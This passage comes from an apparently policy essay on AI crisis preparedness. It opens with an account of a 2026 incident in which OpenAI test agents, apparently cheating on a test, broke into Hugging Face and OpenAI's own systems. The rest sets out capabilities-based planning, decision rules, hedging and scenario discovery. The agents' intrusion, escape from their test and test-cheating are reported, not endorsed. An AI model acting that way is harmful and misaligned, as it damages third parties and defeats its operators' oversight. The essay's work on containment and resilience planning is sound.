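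Even OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. In late June its staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and decided not to stop it. In early July they found that agents had taken over an internal system, fixed the problem and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the company noticed the hacking only after somebody had notified the FBI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September an independent researcher in Germany traced related activity back to 13 May. OpenAI had by then disclosed part of that activity, but other researchers thought the probing went further than its report described.

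Hugging Face's response supports the players' interest in no-regret actions. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords without knowing who had attacked it. But it couldn't stop the agents at their source, and somebody had to know where they came from to switch them off. On 19 July, agents in other tests were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI began shutting the tests down only after it started to investigate.

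A government focused only on China might have made Hugging Face's defence harder. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with models from Anthropic, whose safeguards blocked much of the work, and then switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A ban on Chinese models would have removed that option, even though the attack was by American agents on an American company.

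The two cases differ most in how much harm the agents did. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and the company found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models. The Hugging Face agents also had a purpose that people could understand and an owner, OpenAI, that could shut them down. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all use of the model that did most of the damage. The players in the exercise had no owner to call. Their hardest decision was whether to confront China or ask for its help, and nobody had to make that choice in July.

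People still disagree about who was responsible for the attack. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that calling the agents rogue takes some of the blame off OpenAI, even though people decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, replied in effect that the agents had chosen the target and planned the attack almost entirely by themselves. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls the story of machines going rogue a distraction from the real problem.

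Both descriptions can be accurate, and they are useful for different decisions. A lawmaker who wants to prevent another such attack should probably treat OpenAI as responsible, since a company can follow rules and pay damages. A company defending its network has to plan for the agents, because they can find a way in that no person at OpenAI chose. For the stay-ahead plan, the threat is inside an American laboratory under either description. The attack shows that a plan to stop foreign spies is not enough, but one attack with limited damage doesn't show that runaway agents are now a greater danger than rival states.

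### Actors that planners still miss

A list of actors could go on indefinitely. "Insider" can mean an employee, a contractor, a supplier or a cleaner, and each of them could be greedy, angry, frightened or careless. Planners can reasonably stop adding actors when a new one wouldn't change their plans. For example, a bribed engineer and an angry one call for much the same safeguards, so one scenario can cover both. A careless engineer needs a separate scenario, because safeguards designed to detect suspicious behaviour may miss an honest mistake. Planners can also keep the list short by planning for what an attacker could do without specifying who the attacker is.

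Vivid scenarios also draw attention away from dull ones. People are more likely to remember robots killing 26 people in Los Angeles than that many of OpenAI's tests shared one password, or that a staff member looked at an alert in June and let the test continue. Yet the password and the alert matter more for preventing a repeat. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. For each exciting scenario, planners could write a boring one with the same amount of damage.

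The hardest limit to overcome is the designer's imagination. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Pavel and colleagues quote, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Exercise designers who hide the culprit from the players still have to think of the culprit themselves. RAND's designers foresaw uncontrolled agents more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, but they gave the agents no known motive, while the agents in the real attack were cheating on a test.

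Designers can reduce this problem by giving up some control. A facilitator could draw the culprit at random after the first turn, so that the designer can't steer every group towards the same answer. A separate team could play the attacker and choose its own methods, or the players could write the second turn for another group. Real incidents are useful too, especially small ones that nobody planned. In May 2026, for example, one of OpenAI's agents couldn't find a file and left a note asking other agents to upload it, which few designers would have chosen as the start of a story about a major cyberattack.

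## Planning for capabilities instead of named enemies

Planners who can't list every possible attacker can prepare for what the country would have to do after an attack, whoever was behind it. American defence planners moved towards this approach after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which they had planned against for four decades. Conetta and Knight (1998), in *Dueling with Uncertainty*, quote General Colin Powell, then the most senior US military officer, telling Congress in 1991, "I'm running out of demons. I'm down to Kim Il Sung and Castro."

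### The trouble with one big enemy

In threat-based planning, planners name an opponent, write a fixed scenario for a war against it, and work out what forces they would need to win. The scenario specifies who attacks, how much warning the defenders get and which units each side has. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), the RAND analyst Paul Davis calls this "a trick" that worked reasonably well during the Cold War. The Soviet Union threatened the United States in so many places and ways that a force built to fight it could handle most other jobs. In the 1990s the Pentagon replaced it with Iraq and North Korea in its scenarios, and assumed that both had larger armies than seemed likely.

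A scenario that is hard in one way is often easy in another. A huge army, for example, takes time to assemble, so the defenders get plenty of warning. Davis found that the Pentagon's supposed worst cases tested some capabilities severely but made very optimistic assumptions about others. The stay-ahead plan has the same weakness. Chinese intelligence may be the most skilled thief an American laboratory will face, but it answers to a government that Washington can threaten or talk to. Runaway AI agents could be less skilled and still be harder to stop, because they answer to no government.

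The Pentagon adopted capabilities-based planning in 2001. Davis defines it as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within a budget that forces choices. He thinks calling it the opposite of threat-based planning is misleading, because planners still have to study threats but no longer rely on just one or two.

### Exploring the space of scenarios

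Davis starts with a long list of possible conflicts. His own example has 15, from a Chinese attack on Taiwan to American attacks on Latin American drug lords. At this stage each is little more than a name. Planners then describe each conflict by its variables, which he sorts into six groups:

- the political context, including allies and warning time
- each side's objectives and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
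- how well those forces fight, given their training and morale
- terrain and weather
- other assumptions, such as how fast an army can move

A scenario assigns one value to every variable, and the scenario space is the set of all possible combinations. "War with Iraq" therefore covers a huge number of scenarios, and the differences between them can matter more than whether the enemy is Iraq.

Planners explore the space one mission at a time. Davis's main example is stopping an invading army within 100 km, roughly the depth of Kuwait, using only aircraft and missiles. A simplified version of the calculation, which leaves out reinforcements, is

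distance = speed × (delay + vehicles ÷ (kills × aircraft))

Here "delay" is the number of days before American aircraft can get past the enemy's air defences, "vehicles" is how many armoured vehicles the army must lose before it stops, and "kills" is how many each aircraft destroys per day.

Suppose the army moves 35 km a day and stops after losing 1,000 vehicles, and the defenders want to stop it within 100 km. If 200 aircraft can start attacking after one day, and each destroys four vehicles a day, the army gets 79 km. If they can't start for five days, it gets 219 km. Extra aircraft wouldn't solve this, because the army covers 175 km before they can start, so the money should go on defeating air defences faster. If the delay is one day but the army moves 70 km a day, the defenders need almost 600 aircraft or some way to slow it down. Davis's fuller analysis also found that the 100 km goal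 was achievable only when several conditions were favourable at once.

He drew a similar result as a map, with the date when American forces start to deploy on one axis and the strength of the enemy on the other. Forces that started late would almost surely fail, even against fairly small enemies. A small force that could deploy very quickly would make success possible in much of that area, though only with some luck, such as capable local allies. Planners using this method judge an investment by how much of the map it improves, much more than by its effect on the standard scenario, which is a single point on the map.

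The last step is to choose what to buy. In a made-up example, Davis scores the existing force at 5 out of 10. A package of small guided bombs raises the score to 6.2 for $50 million, while a package of command and surveillance systems raises it to 7.0 for $2 billion. The bombs rank first because they raise the score far more per dollar. The ranking depends on how much weight planners give to each goal, so Davis recommends repeating the ranking from about three different points of view. Officials who disagree about strategy may still find some purchases near the top of every list.

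A large department can't repeat the whole exploration for every decision. In a 2012 review of RAND's work on uncertainty, Davis explains how planners can explore once to find a few test scenarios that each strain a different ability. A study of long-range conventional strikes used three, testing how quickly forces could respond, whether they could find moving targets and whether they could destroy buried facilities. For an AI incident, the test scenarios might involve agents that spread within minutes, an insider whose access looks normal, and a failure that stops banks, hospitals and phone networks at the same time.

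### Flexibility, adaptiveness and robustness

Davis wants forces to be flexible, adaptive and robust. By the RAND review's definitions, flexible forces can take on different missions, adaptive forces can cope with circumstances nobody expected, and robust forces can withstand shocks.

A government team that responds to AI incidents is flexible if the people who investigate stolen models can also help contain runaway agents. It is adaptive if it can still contain the agents after discovering that they have got into its own phones and email. It is robust if it keeps working after losing its main data centre. The three qualities overlap, and "robust" is also commonly used to describe a policy that works across many different scenarios.

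Each quality has a drawback. A team with a spare data centre and staff trained for several jobs will look inefficient in a year when nothing goes wrong.

### Which functions work against every attacker

Applied to AI, the method gives a list of functions a government needs and a way to check each one against different culprits. The table applies the method to an attack or accident that disrupts important services, and its entries are illustrative judgements.

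| Function | Rival state | Criminal group | Insider | Runaway AI agents | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the incident | Works | Works | Harder, because the access looks normal | Works if monitoring is fast enough | Works |
| Isolate affected systems | Works | Works | Works if it includes the insider's accounts | Works if the agents haven't spread | Works |
| Run essential services without AI | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works |
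| Restore services | Works | Works | Works | Works once no copies remain | Works once engineers fix the fault |
| Attribute the incident | Intelligence work | Police work | Staff records and interviews | Records from whoever runs the agents | Engineering tests |
| Stop the cause | Pressure on a government | Arrests, often abroad | Removal of access | Shutdown of every machine running them | Withdrawal of the faulty system |
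| Deter a repeat | Threat of retaliation | Threat of prison | Threat of dismissal or prison | Perhaps only through the company running them | Liability for the damage |
| Negotiate | With the government | Perhaps over a ransom | Perhaps over the return of stolen material | No known counterpart | Nobody to negotiate with |

Detection, isolation, fallbacks and recovery are useful against any actor, although some details change. Attribution is also always useful, but it requires different experts for different actors. Deterrence and negotiation depend almost entirely on who is responsible.

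Counting the columns where each function works is a poor way to rank the functions, because the culprits aren't equally likely or equally dangerous. A function that works only against a rival state could still be the most valuable one if it prevents a war.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper from July, recommends many measures that work against any adversary. Companies can limit how many orders an AI agent places per hour, record which agent took each action and keep a way to switch agents off. Infrastructure operators can preserve manual controls. Data centre operators can learn to shut down one customer's system without cutting off the others.

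Most of these measures work even if no one knows who caused the incident. Jackson notes that having to identify who was responsible can delay the use of other government tools, as the Robot Insurgency players found.

Operators still need to know what went wrong, and Jackson wants them to be able to investigate quickly, to fix the problem and to regain the public's confidence. But finding the cause of a failure is often easier than finding out who is responsible. A power company could learn that an agent had overloaded the grid, and block it, long before anyone knew whether the agent was faulty or a foreign government had tampered with it.

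A function that looks workable in a plan may also be impossible to carry out. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson expects it to be much more complicated for local officials to cut off a data centre they suspect of running a harmful agent. They may lack the legal authority, and they may not know which machines to turn off.

### Resilience as a way to compete

Jackson also has an argument for people who care mainly about beating China. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. A country that reaches advanced AI first will gain benefits and suffer accidents year after year. A slower country that handles accidents better could eventually end up better off.

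In his illustration, the slower country's costs are 5% lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, accidents cost the leader 90 a year, and the follower starts two years later. The leader then gains 10 a year and the follower 14.5, so the follower overtakes about six and a half years after the leader began. If accidents cost the leader only 50 a year, the follower overtakes 42 years after the leader began. A small advantage in resilience therefore decides the contest only if accidents use up most of AI's benefits.

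The example also leaves out anything the leader might do with its head start, such as improving its own safety or denying others the technology. Jackson recognises that a leader could keep the benefits to itself for a while, but does not expect this to last. If he is wrong, resilience would still reduce the damage but might not change who wins.

He sets aside the most extreme outcomes, including human extinction, and says that resilience is no argument against prevention. That limit is important for a plan about loss of control, because backups and manual controls are useful only if people survive to use them.

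### The "uncertainty hawks"

Conetta and Knight, writing for the Project on Defense Alternatives, argued that planning against uncertainty can justify any budget. The United States spent two-thirds as much on defence as its potential enemies in 1986, and 76% more than them in 1995. Although the danger had shrunk, the Pentagon's 1997 review proposed to keep spending at about 77% of its 1991 level. Conetta and Knight blamed "uncertainty hawks", planners who thought any danger worth preparing for if its probability was above zero. Nobody can prove that a probability is zero, so these planners never have to exclude a scenario and can always justify a larger force.

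The 1997 review defended its "wild card" scenarios by saying that each was unlikely but that at least one would probably happen. The arithmetic can be correct. With ten independent wild cards that each have a 7% chance,

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

But nobody knows which one it will be, so the military would have to prepare for all ten. If each needs its own forces, the country pays for ten sets of forces, each with only a 7% chance of being needed.

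Conetta and Knight also criticised planners who start from a weakness and work backwards to an enemy who could exploit it. The existence of a weakness doesn't mean that anyone can exploit it or is trying to. The same criticism applies to planning for AI, because someone can always imagine an agent clever enough to beat the latest defence and use that to request funding for another defence.

### Replies to the objection

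Naming the enemy doesn't keep budgets down either. Conetta and Knight themselves point out that the Pentagon exaggerated the threat from named opponents. North Korea had almost 4,000 tanks, but a Brookings study that adjusted for quality found they were equivalent to about 1,500 American tanks. Conetta and Knight blamed the requirement to fight two regional wars at once, more than any other policy, for high spending. Davis also wanted to move away from that requirement, because the Pentagon had turned two illustrative wars into a fixed test.

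Costs also don't have to rise with the number of scenarios, because one capability can serve in many of them. Ten AI incidents might all require the same backups and ability to disconnect a data centre. This reply is strong for functions that work against any actor, but weak for the other functions in the table.

Davis's own answer is to include a budget limit in his definition of capabilities-based planning. He rejects "a blank-check policy" of preparing for anything that might conceivably happen. For example, he says the Pentagon keeps enough parachute troops to drop a brigade but not a division, because a division would be expensive and planners struggled to find a situation that called for one. Planners can therefore consider a wide range of scenarios and still decide not to fund some capabilities.

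The limit helps planners decide what to buy first, but not how large the budget should be. Davis says the budget's size depends partly on a widely shared sense of threat, which Conetta and Knight accused planners of inflating. In the 2012 RAND review, he also admits that the Pentagon often failed to make the choices needed to stay within its budget in the early days of capabilities-based planning. Conetta and Knight's objection was a fair prediction of how officials would misuse the method.

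Conetta and Knight wanted planners to set priorities by asking what was likely. Davis's reply to this kind of argument is that a war may be unlikely only because the country is ready for it. This can happen, but anyone defending a budget can claim credit for an attack that never came. The reply also doesn't apply to accidents, which nobody can deter, so planners with enough past cases can use probabilities to plan for them.

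The attacks of September 2001 count against both sides. In 1998 Conetta and Knight thought unconventional attacks had limited potential unless a superpower supported the attackers, and they were thinking mostly about states. The Pentagon had been imagining and gaming a wide range of new threats since about 1996, but Davis reports that the analysis behind its spending had barely changed by 2001.

A government could reduce the problem by setting a provisional budget for AI resilience before it hears individual proposals. Anyone asking for a new capability would then have to say which incidents it would help with and what the government should stop funding to pay for it.

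### When planners still need a name

Davis wants planners to keep using named scenarios. People think harder about a problem when it feels real, and details reveal needs that a general description would miss. A helicopter designer who has pictured a desert war is more likely to protect the blades from dust. In his 2012 review for RAND, Davis calls the Pentagon's early refusal to discuss scenarios about specific adversaries an unfortunate twist. He would use such scenarios to find out what forces need to do, and then test those forces across a wider range of scenarios.

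Some policies have to be aimed at a specific actor. A threat deters only an actor who hears it, believes it and can decide not to act, so the government making the threat has to know what that actor values. An agreement needs a partner who can keep it. The United States can warn Beijing not to steal its models or agree to a pause with Beijing, but it can't warn or agree to a pause with an adversary defined only by its capabilities.

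When a plan names a party, it doesn't always have to be the attacker. The RAND review describes a study, written in the months after September 2001, that advised against treating al-Qaeda as a single enemy. The study divided it into parts, including its public supporters, and argued that the United States could influence or even deter many of them. Runaway AI agents may be impossible to threaten, but the owners of the company that trained them and of the data centre that runs them could be threatened, because they have something to lose.

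The stay-ahead plan could therefore fund detection, isolation, fallbacks and recovery from one budget that doesn't depend on who the attacker is. Export controls, threats of retaliation and talks with Beijing would remain in a separate China policy, which planners would test against three scenarios, in which China is racing, frightened or lying.

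## Choosing policies that hold up across scenarios

Few policies do best in every scenario. Export controls might help if China is racing but do harm if it is frightened, and officials would have to decide whether to keep them without knowing which scenario they are in. To do that, they need a rule for weighing a good result in one scenario against a bad result in another.

### Four decision rules

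Suppose a government is choosing between three policies. "Race" is the stay-ahead plan, "Resilience" spends the money on detection, backups and recovery instead, and "Deal" seeks an agreement with Beijing to slow down. The table shows invented scores for each policy in three scenarios, where higher is better.

| Policy | China racing | China cooperating | Unexpected actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8 | 6 | 1 |
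| Resilience | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Deal | 2 | 9 | 5 |

In the formulas below, u(a, s) is the score of policy a in scenario s, and p(s) is the probability of that scenario.

The best-known rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected value, which is its average score weighted by probability:

choose a to maximise Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Σ means "add up over all the scenarios". If the three scenarios are equally likely, Resilience averages 6, Deal about 5.3 and Race 5. If a Chinese race has probability p and the other two scenarios split the rest equally, Race averages 8p + 3.5(1 − p) and Resilience averages 4p + 7(1 − p), so Race has the highest expected value only when p is above about 47%.

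A government that can't agree on probabilities could compare worst cases instead. It finds each policy's lowest score and picks the policy whose lowest score is highest:

choose a to maximise [the minimum of u(a, s) over all s]

The lowest scores are 1 for Race, 4 for Resilience and 2 for Deal, so Resilience wins. The rule is very cautious, because following it would mean giving up a huge gain in every other scenario to avoid a slightly worse result in the worst one.

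Regret is the gap between a policy's score in a scenario and the best score any listed policy gets there:

R(a, s) = [the maximum of u(b, s) over all listed policies b] − u(a, s)

The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If China is racing, for example, the best available score is 8, so a government that chose Deal and got 2 has a regret of 6.

| Policy | China racing | China cooperating | Unexpected actor | Largest regret |
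|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Resilience | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Deal | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Resilience wins again. Unlike the worst-case rule, this one doesn't blame a policy for a bad result that no other policy could have avoided.

Finally, a government can set a minimum standard t and choose the policy that meets it in the most scenarios:

choose a to maximise [the number of scenarios in which u(a, s) ≥ t]

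With a standard of 4, Resilience passes in all three scenarios and the others pass in two. With a standard of 5, all three policies pass in two. The government should therefore set the standard before it sees the scores, so that officials can't choose whichever one favours their policy. Ben-Haim (2015), in *Dealing with uncertainty in strategic decision-making*, suggests where to set it. He tells military planners to identify the outcomes they must achieve for the result to be acceptable, then choose the decision that achieves them "over the widest range of surprise". Counting the scenarios in which a policy passes is a rough way of measuring that range.

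The scores deserve as much debate as the probabilities. Suppose the unexpected actor is a group of runaway AI agents that does lasting damage to the whole country, and officials decide that Race's score in that scenario should be −50 instead of 1. The chance that China is racing would then have to be 88%, up from 47%, for Race to have the highest expected value.

### How the list changes the answer

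Without the unexpected actor, Race has the smallest maximum regret, at 3, compared with 4 for Resilience and 6 for Deal. It also has the best worst case, at 6. A government that had considered only China would choose Race, and its arithmetic would be correct.

Regret also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds a crash programme that scores 12 if China is racing, 1 if China is cooperating and 0 against an unexpected actor. The best score if China is racing rises from 8 to 12, so Resilience's regret in that scenario rises from 4 to 8. Race's largest regret is still 7, which is now the lowest of any policy, so a government using the rule would switch from Resilience to Race. It would do so even though it would not choose the crash programme itself, whose largest regret is 8.

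Some people defend this result because a missed chance to score 12 is a real loss, but that defence works only if the government could have carried out the crash programme. Planners should list only policies that the government could adopt. Otherwise, an official who wanted Race could get it chosen by proposing something more extreme. The other three rules don't have this problem because adding a policy never changes how they rank the existing ones.

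Counting scenarios has a different weakness: the result depends on how planners divide them. If they split the unexpected actor into a criminal group, an insider and runaway agents, and give all three the old scores, the table has five scenarios. With a standard of 5, Resilience and Deal now pass in four of them and Race in only two, although nobody has learned anything new. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which counts how many AI crises each government capability would help with. They call leaving out weights "a stance and not neutrality", because the choice of scenarios then determines the weights.

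### Hedges and what they cost

A government can often improve a policy in the table by adding smaller measures.

No-regret actions are the easiest to justify because they are worth taking in every scenario considered. For example, replacing a password that many AI agents share costs little and makes a laboratory safer from spies, criminals and the agents themselves. The name is slightly misleading, because a no-regret action is better than doing nothing in every scenario, but the same money might do more good elsewhere.

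A hedging action prepares for an assumption to fail, and it usually costs something if the assumption holds. Suppose the government keeps Race but pays for backups and for ways to disconnect a data centre. The money and delay lower its score by half a point in both China scenarios, while its score against an unexpected actor rises from 1 to 5:

| Policy | China racing | China cooperating | Unexpected actor |
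|---|---|---|---|
| Race with backups | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

The price of this hedge is half a point in each scenario where the country doesn't need it. If q is the probability of needing the hedge, c its price when the country doesn't need it, and g the net gain when it does, the hedge raises the expected value when

q > c/(c + g)

Here c is 0.5 and g is 4, so the backups are worth having if the chance of an unexpected actor is above about 11%. They also reduce Race's maximum regret from 7 to 3.5, which is lower than Resilience's 4. Race with backups still has the smallest maximum regret, at 4.5, when the crash programme is included as an option.

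Hedges can also have downsides that outweigh their benefits. If the backups slowed development so much that Race lost three points in each China scenario, they would be justified only if the chance of an unexpected actor were at least 43%. Supporters of a hedge therefore need to estimate its downsides, including any delay, as well as describe the disaster it would help with.

A shaping action makes a scenario more or less likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that China is racing, and the other two scenarios split the rest equally. Race then averages 6.2 and Deal only 4. But if signing the agreement would itself cut the chance of a Chinese race to 10%, Deal averages 6.5 and becomes the best of the three original policies. The same reasoning counts against Race if an American crash effort would persuade Beijing to start its own.

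Some choices are easier to undo than others. A government can restore a safety rule within months, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Sullivan and Feldman want officials to ask which policies they could reverse if the future they expect becomes less likely, and which would do damage if their forecast was wrong. When two policies score about the same, the reversible one is usually better, because the government may know more in a year.

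A policy can include conditions for changing course. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a "safety valve", which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cost from rising too far. An agreement to slow down AI could similarly include a clause that ends it if either country refuses to let inspectors into a data centre. But flexibility also has a drawback, because a company is less likely to spend ten years building safer hardware for a rule that might soon disappear.

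RAND's AGI Rideout strategy combines several of these ideas. Frelinger and Mueller drew on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. In nuclear strategy, a country rides out an attack by keeping enough of its forces safe to respond afterwards. Submarines that could survive a surprise attack gave both superpowers less reason to strike first. The AGI strategy is a hedge because a resilient AI industry and prepared armed forces would limit the damage if a rival got ahead. It is also a shaping action because a rival who expects an attack to fail is less likely to try one.

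Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to leave future leaders as many options as possible. They also want to avoid disrupting American progress, so people who favour Race would give up little by hedging. The strategy depends heavily on the assumption that a country that reaches AGI second can still defend itself. If the first country would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, hedging would not protect the second, and the case for Race or Deal would be much stronger. The strategy also doesn't try to slow development, so it does little to stop a laboratory from losing control of its systems.

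### Running a plan through thousands of futures

Real uncertainties span more possibilities than a three-column table can show. China might be two months behind or 20, and a laboratory might notice an escaped agent within an hour or a month. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making to handle this in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (RAND, 2003). They ask how to choose actions today that will be consistent with long-term interests, which is easier to work on than predicting what the long term will bring.

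Robust decision making came partly from an argument about computer war games. In 1982 a British fleet took weeks to reach the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had seized. Sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who built combat simulations to use the time to predict the war. The model builders declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what use insight was if it came from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. In robust decision making, a model that can't predict one war can still be useful because it may show which plans would fail across a wide range of possible wars.

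The method goes roughly like this:

1. Officials and analysts agree on the goals, the policies to compare, the uncertain factors, and a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs each policy through thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions under which a policy misses its goals.
4. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions and run it again.
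5. Officials compare the surviving policies, including what each one gives up.

Step 4 often produces an adaptive policy, which calls for one action now and a different one if a particular condition appears. Analysts then have to test the new version as thoroughly as the old one, because a fix for one weakness can create another. For example, a rule that shuts down a data centre at the first sign of trouble would stop runaway agents sooner, but it would also give attackers an easy way to trigger a shutdown.

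RAND tried the method on a military problem with much better data than AI has. Lempert, Warren and colleagues asked in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016) what mix of air-launched weapons the United States should stock. They built a fast model that assigned weapons to targets and placed it inside a program that generated many thousands of possible 20-year series of military campaigns. They then tested different weapon mixes against those futures.

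The study found a robust strategy, but its success depended on the rules for replacing weapons after each campaign as well as on which weapons were bought first. Over 20 years, a stock that suits the first war may be badly unbalanced by the third if planners reorder the wrong things. Testing against a single standard war would have hidden this problem, because the stock would never have needed refilling. As a proof of concept, the study shows that analysts can apply the method to defence planning, but not whether the Pentagon would buy better weapons by using it.

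### Scenario discovery

Simulating 10,000 futures produces too many results for analysts to read. Scenario discovery reduces them to a few descriptions. In this method, a scenario is a set of future conditions in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*). Planners normally write the scenarios before testing the policy, but here they test the policy first and derive the scenarios from its failures.

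*Scenario discovery* (2025), a lecture on the method of that name, points out that people often see hand-picked scenarios as arbitrary or biased, and that it is hard to know in advance which few will matter. The method partly answers this complaint, because anyone who has the model and the results can check where a scenario came from. But people still choose the model, the goals and the range of each uncertain factor.

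The software looks for a "box", meaning a range for each of a few factors, that contains many failures and few successes. Two measures describe how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stay-ahead plan fails in 2,000 of 10,000 simulated futures. One box contains the 1,500 futures in which laboratories take more than three days to notice an escaped agent and most data centres can't disconnect a single customer. The plan fails in 1,200 of them, so the box has 60% coverage and 80% density. If analysts drop the condition about data centres, the box grows to 3,000 futures with 1,800 failures, which raises its coverage to 90% and lowers its density to 60%.

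A widely used algorithm, the patient rule induction method, starts with a box around all the futures. In this example, that box has a coverage of 100% and a density of 20%. The algorithm repeatedly shaves a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal raises density the most. Analysts decide where to stop, and can use TMIP-EMAT, a software package that includes the algorithm, to see a series of boxes with different balances of coverage and density. They usually also prefer a box with few conditions, so that officials can understand it.

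The small, dense box is better for deciding exactly what to fix, and the large one is better for making sure a fix deals with most of the danger. Benjamin Bryant, who wrote software for this kind of search, writes in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) that finding the conditions behind unacceptable outcomes lets decision-makers create hedging strategies. In the invented example, the obvious hedges are faster monitoring and equipment for disconnecting one customer at a time.

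A density of 80% means that the plan fails in 80% of the simulated futures in the box. This equals the real chance of failure under those conditions only if the model is right and analysts sampled the futures in proportion to their likelihood. Analysts often sample evenly across each range instead, so that they don't have to estimate likelihoods.

### Why AI policy lacks suitable models

Analysts modelling munitions can use test data on how often a weapon hits its target. To model AI policy, they would need to estimate how much faster a laboratory works with twice as many chips, how the Chinese government reacts to a new American programme, and how often AI agents escape when developers hurry. Researchers have some evidence on chips but very little on the other two, and the answers could change with the next generation of systems.

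Models for robust decision making can be useful even if they predict poorly. Analysts can try a range of values for a number they don't know, and they can run several models when they disagree about how the world works. But they can't vary a factor that nobody included in the models, such as a criminal group.

The formal models of AI competition are still small. The games Root uses help in studying deterrence, but they have only two main players, the United States and China, so they can't be used to score a policy against an insider. Jackson varies the cost of AI accidents across four intermediate scenarios, which comes closer to testing a policy against different futures, but with far fewer than 10,000 cases.

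*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an online essay, argues by contrast that forecasting should be easier than usual when AI advances quickly, because one factor, access to AI capabilities, would overwhelmingly determine which countries come out ahead. It also argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. If that is right, a fairly simple model might be enough. But the claim depends on followers being unable to copy or steal the leader's work, which Sullivan and Feldman leave open. The essay also assumes that countries don't coordinate to prevent dangerous development, so it can't show how well Deal would work.

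In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues used human judgement instead of simulation. They collected 28 scenarios about runaway AI, seizures of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Within each group, they chose scenarios with different combinations of answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm. They also listed 65 things a government might need to do, each combining an action with a target, such as containing AI systems that are already in use.

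For each capability in each scenario, the raters asked whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then rated its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. The team chose coarse scales because, with so few raters, it trusted a rough ordering more than precise scores.

The researchers ranked the capabilities by five rules. One counted the scenarios in which a capability would help without serious side effects, another counted only those in which it would be decisive, and another covered only scenarios that threatened human existence. Organising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the one that counted decisive effects. Organising institutions would be decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing systems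 already in use would be decisive in 32%, the highest share.

If that pattern held, a government could start with coordination before settling on a rule. But some of the agreement comes from how the team wrote the rules, since all five require a capability to be at least moderately effective. The ratings are also limited, because the researchers had time to assess only 13 of the 65 capabilities, did the rating themselves, and rated each capability at most twice.

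In some of their loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary and had no substitute. A government with 11 of them might look well prepared and still fail. None of the four decision rules would reveal this if planners scored each capability separately and added up the scores, so planners need to score whole packages of measures.

Rating all 65 capabilities against all 28 scenarios would mean filling in 1,820 cells, each requiring several judgements and preferably several raters. The team tried using language models as raters but wants to check them against experts before relying on them. For now, a planner with a week for the exercise would probably learn more from scoring a small table and debating the scores carefully.

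### Should scenarios come with odds?

Sullivan and Feldman want policymakers to think in probabilities about eight possible worlds. Policymakers would use the world they think most likely as their base case, and intelligence agencies would update the odds of all eight as evidence came in. By contrast, the UK Government Office for Science published its five AI scenarios for 2030 without saying how likely any of them is.

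The best argument for assigning odds is that a government can't avoid weighing scenarios. Resilience and Race score the same if China cooperates, so the choice between them depends on the other two scenarios, a Chinese race and an unexpected actor. Race has the higher expected value only if a Chinese race is more than 1.75 times as likely as an unexpected actor. An official who chooses Resilience while refusing to discuss probabilities has still made a choice that fits some probabilities better than others. Stating the odds lets colleagues challenge them and lets the government revise its decision when the evidence changes. Odds also let planners credit a shaping action for making a bad scenario less likely.

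The best argument against assigning probabilities to scenarios is that if one has a 60% chance, a busy department will tend to plan for that one. Mengesha and colleagues describe how pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, while preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. They also note that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks below a likelihood of one in 100,000 years or beyond a two-year horizon, so a risk that nobody can estimate well may never reach the people who would prepare for it.

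The pandemic case is weaker evidence against assigning probabilities to risks than it first appears, because the register correctly identified a pandemic as a serious danger. The government's mistake was preparing for too narrow a version of it, and it could have made that mistake without using probabilities. The likelihood cut-off is better evidence, because it turns a very uncertain guess into a decision to stop thinking about a risk.

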